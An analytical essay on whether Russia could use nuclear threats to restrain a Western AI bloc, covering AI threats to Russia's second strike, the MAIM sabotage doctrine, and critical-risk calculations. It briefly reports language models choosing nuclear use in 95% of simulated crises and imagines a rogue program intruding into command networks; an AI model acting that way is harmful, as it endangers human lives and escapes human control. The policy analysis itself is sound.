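Russia's nuclear threats caused some delay in Western military aid to Ukraine, as governments hesitated over each new weapon they sent. An AI bloc would send nothing across Russia's borders. Moscow would have a strong reason to risk nuclear war over the bloc only if its AI endangered the Russian state. The most direct way for AI to do that would be to remove Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

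### What AI could do to Russia's second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could try to destroy every Russian nuclear weapon at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with each of these, but not enough for any to succeed. They stress how uncertain any forecast is.

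Truck-mounted missiles look like the easiest target. American satellites and intercepts probably already produce more data than analysts can read, and a model trained on pictures of the launchers could greatly shrink the area to search, which the attacker would then cover with warheads. But the attacker would have to destroy every launcher. Russia has about 200, and a 99% chance of destroying each one would give only a 13% chance of destroying them all. On average, two would survive. A 95% chance of destroying them all would require a 99.97% chance for each launcher.

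This calculation treats each launcher's chance of surviving as independent, but one good decoy trick could fool the attacker's software everywhere. The result would then be closer to all or nothing, and no one could test beforehand which it would be. But Russia normally keeps most of its launchers in known garrisons and only a few of its submarines at sea, so a surprise attack in peacetime would have fewer hidden weapons to find.

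Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, and modern boats make little noise while shipping is making the ocean louder. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense steel hulls, and satellites that pick up faint wakes on the surface. Russia could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cited, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for the next 20 years and beyond.

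The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, which is a worrying precedent for Moscow. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Russian boats now operate mostly near home, where their own navy can protect them. Russia has 704 deployed warheads for 13 boats, or about 54 each, so a single boat that escaped could destroy dozens of cities.

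Missile defence is less likely to succeed. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and it can release decoys that cost far less than interceptors. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from Russian missile tests, which Russia can stage to mislead it. Winter-Levy said Washington was discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

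Command systems are the hardest part to judge, because AI is already changing hacking. An intruder might delay a launch order long enough for the attacker's missiles to arrive. But rehearsing on the real network would risk discovery, and Moscow might take the intrusion as the start of a war. Russia also has Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to trigger retaliation if the leadership is dead. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, told the weekly Zvezda in 2018 that Perimeter still worked but could launch only the missiles that had survived the first attack.

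*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a country without good AI still pays $1 million per missile, the attacker runs out first. The country leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, and underwater drones that follow any submarine they find. The paper also argues that very accurate, low-yield warheads could keep deaths in the target country to tens of thousands, which would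 weaken the taboo against using them.

The saving looks smaller on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research takes 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%, and both are largely desk work. The remaining 31–51% goes mainly on building and launching the rockets. If AI made research and administration free, rockets would become two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects savings there too, since a navigation device that sells for over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand. But the forecast does not rely on better robots, and without them such large cuts look optimistic.

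Some of Russia's countermeasures would also stay cheap, however AI changed American costs. A fake launcher under a net costs little, and Russian submarine crews train under Arctic ice, where satellites cannot see a submarine's wake.

A disarming strike on Russia therefore looks unlikely in the next ten years, but Moscow could become alarmed much earlier. American policy has long been to hold Russian nuclear weapons at risk to limit the damage they could do. If better targeting let a first strike destroy 99% of Russia's deployed warheads instead of 90%, about 18 would survive instead of 180. Most academics would say that 18 warheads are plenty to deter anyone, but a Russian planner would be less sure, because American missile defences might stop some of them.

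If AI improved within months instead of years, Russia might not have time to respond. It might not even notice, because a breakthrough in analysing data that the United States already collects would be invisible from outside. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal only gives a state without comparable AI more time. That is plausible if the gap keeps widening for decades, but Russia could still use the time to build more decoys, launchers and warheads.

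Russian officials and officers fear a disarming strike, but they have mostly associated it with American missile defence and precision weapons. In December 2022 Putin told reporters in Bishkek that the United States had a concept of a disarming strike against command systems and that Russia might think about adopting it. When he listed the dangers of AI at Sber's conference in November 2026, the remarks reported by Russian media concerned foreign control, foreign values and cyberattacks. He would be unlikely to discuss a weakness in his arsenal at a bank's conference, so his silence on the subject is weak evidence. Still, there is no public sign that Moscow already sees AI as a threat to its second strike.

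### MAIM and Russia's place in it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, sets out the best-known theory of how states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could overpower every other state, perhaps even by undoing nuclear deterrence. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and if every state expects this, none will try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

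A state's responses could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then to physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Most of this debate concerns the United States and China. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the race as mainly between them, and critics of MAIM usually imagine China making the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, do discuss Russia, which they consider a more dangerous case. They write that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. They also think American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Moscow.

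Russia does not need a strong AI industry to take part in MAIM, because the threat is to stop a rival's project. It has good spies and hackers, and its intelligence services already hire saboteurs in Europe. But arsonists could do only limited damage to American data centres, and a missile would look like the start of a nuclear war. In 2020 two Russian general staff officers, Andrei Sterlin and Alexander Khryapin, wrote in the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that Russia would treat any ballistic missile flying towards it as nuclear, because it could not tell what the missile carried. American officers could not tell what an incoming Russian missile carried either.

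Critics doubt that MAIM would work even between the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states cannot see how far their rivals have got. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily and that most laboratories have weak security. They add that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. Their answer is good on where the work takes place but weaker on how capable the models are, since a satellite can measure a building's cooling equipment but not what the software inside can do.

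Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. Progress comes in small steps, and no single step is obviously the one to fight over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. They also argue that vague red lines can work, because American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack and nobody has tested the limit. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that caused a blackout, while AI takes over research gradually.

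Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a developer could spread training over many sites, put them underground, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project takes time and money that the developer needs for the race, and that a rival who did it anyway would reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and sabotage, the only threat left would be a ballistic missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Russia's arsenal would then matter most, because Moscow would have no other way to interfere.

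Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that MAIM gives a determined state little reason to stop. Halting its programme is about as bad for it as losing the programme to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. A nuclear threat avoids this objection because nuclear war would be far worse than losing an AI programme, but such a war would also be disastrous for the country that made the threat.

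### How much risk each side would accept

Winter-Levy said that the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the higher risk of nuclear escalation. Critical risk is a numerical measure of that willingness. The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg used a version of it in his 1959 lectures on blackmail.

Suppose a state in a confrontation can yield or stand firm. Yielding has the value Y. If it stands firm, there is a chance p of disaster, with value D, and otherwise it prevails, with value W. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p) × W + p × D. It is better than yielding as long as

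p < (W − Y) / (W − D)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of nuclear war at which the state still prefers standing firm to yielding. If prevailing is worth 0 and nuclear war −100, a state that rates yielding at −20 will accept a risk of up to 20%, and one that rates it at −90 will accept up to 90%.

The value of yielding depends on how likely Putin thinks it is that the leader in AI will be "ruler of the world." Suppose Russia would lose 20 points by living with an ordinary Western lead in AI and 90 points if the lead let the West dictate to everyone. In 2017 Putin spoke as if the leader were certain to rule, which makes yielding worth −90 and the critical risk 90%. If he thought domination had an even chance, yielding would be worth −55 and the critical risk would be 55%. His revision of November 2026 suggests he now thinks domination is much less likely. If he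 puts the chance at 10%, yielding is worth −27 and the critical risk is 27%.

The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the change matters. The revision makes a nuclear confrontation over AI less attractive to Moscow, if Putin believes what he said.

Even 27% is too high if Russia's demand applies only to the West. If the United States and its allies stopped training frontier models, China would take the lead and Russia would depend on it even more, so Russia would be risking nuclear war largely for China's benefit. Prevailing would then be worth less than 0 to Moscow, perhaps −15, and the critical risk would fall to (−15 + 27) / (−15 + 100), or about 14%.

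The same formula applies to the bloc. Its leaders would expect to lose a great deal by stopping alone while China continued, and yielding would also encourage every other nuclear state to try the same threat. They would expect to lose much less by stopping together with China, under inspection, and might lose very little by giving up a particular military system. The table gives illustrative values for three Russian demands, using Putin's 2026 beliefs.

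| Russia's demand | Russia's critical risk | The bloc's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| The bloc stops frontier training and China continues | 14% | 70% |
| The bloc and China both stop, under inspection | 27% | 25% |
| The bloc withdraws submarine-tracking sensors from the Barents Sea | 60% | 5% |

If the risk rises step by step and both sides know each other's critical risk, the side with the lower one gives way first. Russia would lose a confrontation over the bloc's AI training and win one over sensors that threaten its submarines. Demanding a joint halt would be most dangerous, because the two critical risks are nearly equal and each side could reasonably expect the other to back down.

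The belief that one winner takes everything raises both sides' critical risk, the highest chance of war each will accept before yielding. If Moscow thinks it will be subjugated if the bloc leads, and Washington thinks it will be subjugated if the bloc loses its lead, both might accept a 90% chance of war. Amodei's comparison of a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen encourages that belief in Western capitals, as Putin's sentence did in Moscow.

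The formula doesn't allow for compromise, and it assumes that each side knows how much it values each outcome, although nobody can say what living under another country's AI dominance would be like. Winter-Levy made the related point that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, while the consequences of losing an AI race are vague. That probably makes them more willing to yield than the formula implies.

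It also treats the confrontation as a one-time risk, but an AI race lasts for years and small risks add up. With a 2% chance of disaster each month, the cumulative risk reaches 20% after about eleven months and 52% after three years. A state that accepts a total risk of 27% could not sustain such a confrontation for much more than a year. A long contest therefore favours the side that can make gains without provoking the other, which is normally the side quietly training models.

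### A threat without a trigger

To make a nuclear threat believable, Moscow would have to say which act would bring nuclear war and convince the West that it would rather go to war than accept that act. Both are difficult to do against a Western AI bloc.

Suppose the bloc releases a better model every month and Russia loses one point on the scale above with each release. Moscow's critical risk at any given release is 1%, and no sane leader would start a nuclear war over it. After five years Russia has lost 60 points, though no single release was worth a war. Thin slices of the kind Wildeford and Delaney describe weaken nuclear threats even more than they weaken sabotage, because a saboteur can respond to a small step with a small attack.

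AI development also takes place in several competing private companies, none of which announces its most important results in advance. Moscow would have to threaten a government to stop companies it only partly controls. Washington forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT 5.6, but halting the whole industry would take new laws or emergency powers. If the United States promised to stop, Russia would have no way to check. A threat works only if the target believes it will be safe once it complies, and Russia could not credibly promise to leave the United States alone if it couldn't verify compliance.

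The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which makes an opponent stop or undo something. Compellence is usually harder, because the opponent has to back down in public. The bloc's companies are already training frontier models, so Russia would need compellence to stop them. Even the war in Ukraine, where the West delayed sending weapons, mostly provides evidence about deterrence.

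Russia's nuclear doctrine does not support a nuclear threat against a Western AI bloc, because a rival's lead in technology is not among its conditions for nuclear use. Moscow could rewrite the doctrine, but that might not convince Western governments. They saw Russia lower its threshold for nuclear use in November 2024, while Ukrainian troops held part of the Kursk region, and then not use nuclear weapons.

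Karaganov's case for limited nuclear strikes assumes that Russia would hit Europe and that Washington would not retaliate. But most frontier data centres, the obvious targets, are in the United States. A nuclear strike on one of them would almost certainly bring retaliation, and a strike on a European data centre would leave the main American laboratories untouched.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) states that an attack has to prevent the development it punishes, and the same condition applies here. Every few weeks the world adds as much compute as Colossus 2 has, so a few strikes would not prevent development, and a strike large enough to prevent it would be a general nuclear war.

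### Where a threat could work

A Russian nuclear threat is much more believable when it protects Russia's own nuclear forces. Sensors on the Barents seabed, drones that trail submarines, and interceptors in orbit have to be physically deployed, and Russia can see them. Russia's doctrine already allows nuclear use against actions that would disrupt its retaliation. The bloc would also lose little by removing these systems, so its critical risk would be low.

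Russia could also threaten a nuclear explosion in orbit, without targeting anyone on the ground. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and in April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Moscow denies having such plans. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable the radar satellites on which Pimpale's disarming strike depends. It would also damage Chinese satellites and Russia's own, so Moscow would be most likely to make this threat when it already feared an attack.

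A nuclear threat may not stop the most worrying use of AI. If better software finds Russian launchers in data that American satellites have collected for years, Russia would have nothing to see and nothing to demand that the United States remove. It could respond only by moving its launchers more often, building decoys and raising its alert level.

A nuclear threat could also succeed during a crisis that has already begun. If fighting broke out around Kaliningrad, the risk of nuclear war would already be substantial, so Moscow would not need to create that risk in a dispute over a data centre. It could demand that the bloc stop tracking Russia's mobile missiles as they left their garrisons. Western leaders would have good reason to agree, because Russia would have a motive to use its missiles early if it feared losing them.

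The same pressure makes accidents more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Biased assessments contributed to a scare that November, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. Better AI could reduce false alarms, but leaders who expect an attack may collect evidence that confirms their fears and feed it to the AI.

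According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a King's College London study found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. No government is known to let a model decide on a launch, and a simulation has no real victims, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a chatbot's advice during a confrontation.

Nuclear weapons could also limit what the bloc does with its lead, even if they cannot stop it from getting one. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight and still cannot force it to do things it strongly opposes. Russia is in a far stronger position than North Korea. A bloc with much better AI could outcompete Russian companies, hack Russian ministries and win over Russia's partners, but it would run a serious risk of nuclear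 war if it tried to break up the country or overthrow its government. Russia has this protection without making any new threat about AI.

### What might reassure Moscow

Western governments could reduce the danger by promising to leave Russia's nuclear forces alone, but Moscow would probably not believe a verbal promise. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and left it in 2002, and Putin has complained about it ever since. American policy is also to target Russian weapons, which contradicts the promise. Visible restraint, such as keeping submarine-hunting drones out of the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, would be more convincing, but the United States would lose some ability to limit damage if war came anyway. Governments could also follow Lalwani's advice to be careful with talk of racing to build a wonder weapon without giving anything up.

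Sharing the benefits of AI would make a Western lead easier for Russia to accept. In the formula, if access to good models improved the value of yielding from −27 to −17, Russia's critical risk would fall by ten points. Amodei's entente offers benefits of this kind, but only to countries that accept its terms, and Putin would see any service run from abroad as another thing that foreigners could switch off. Models that Russia could run on its own computers would avoid that objection. But the bloc could not control how Russia used them, including in Ukraine, so any Western government seems unlikely to agree while the war lasts.

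Hotlines help prevent a war that neither side wants, though they don't change either side's aims. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 and nuclear risk reduction centres since the 1980s, and Russia used one of these channels to warn of its Oreshnik launch in 2024. An extra line for AI incidents is the easiest remedy to defend, given its low cost. It could let one side explain that a rogue program, not its army, was behind an intrusion into a command network. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what evidence they could show each other, and the receiving side might still suspect a trick.

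Agreed limits would help Russia the most and be the hardest to negotiate. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations, interceptors, or the compute that states use for military research, but doubts that a leading country would sign a treaty that benefits only the weaker side. That doubt seems right for compute. Russia has at most half a percent of the world's total, so it would give up nothing under a cap, and verifying what any given chip is calculating would be very difficult.

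Limits on hardware are more promising because inspectors can count it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Interceptors, tracking drones and radar satellites are at least as easy to observe as missiles in closed containers, although nobody could inspect the software that interprets their data.

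Russia also has something to trade, which answers part of Pimpale's doubt. The United States has wanted limits on Russia's non-strategic warheads for decades, and it would also like restrictions on Poseidon and on nuclear weapons in orbit. Moscow could offer these in return for a ceiling on space-based interceptors and a ban on cyberattacks against command systems. The Trump administration is unlikely to accept a ceiling, because it wants a national missile shield with interceptors in orbit. The nuclear dialogue the leaders promised in Shenzhen has no agenda yet, and such a proposal would not require any American company to stop training models.
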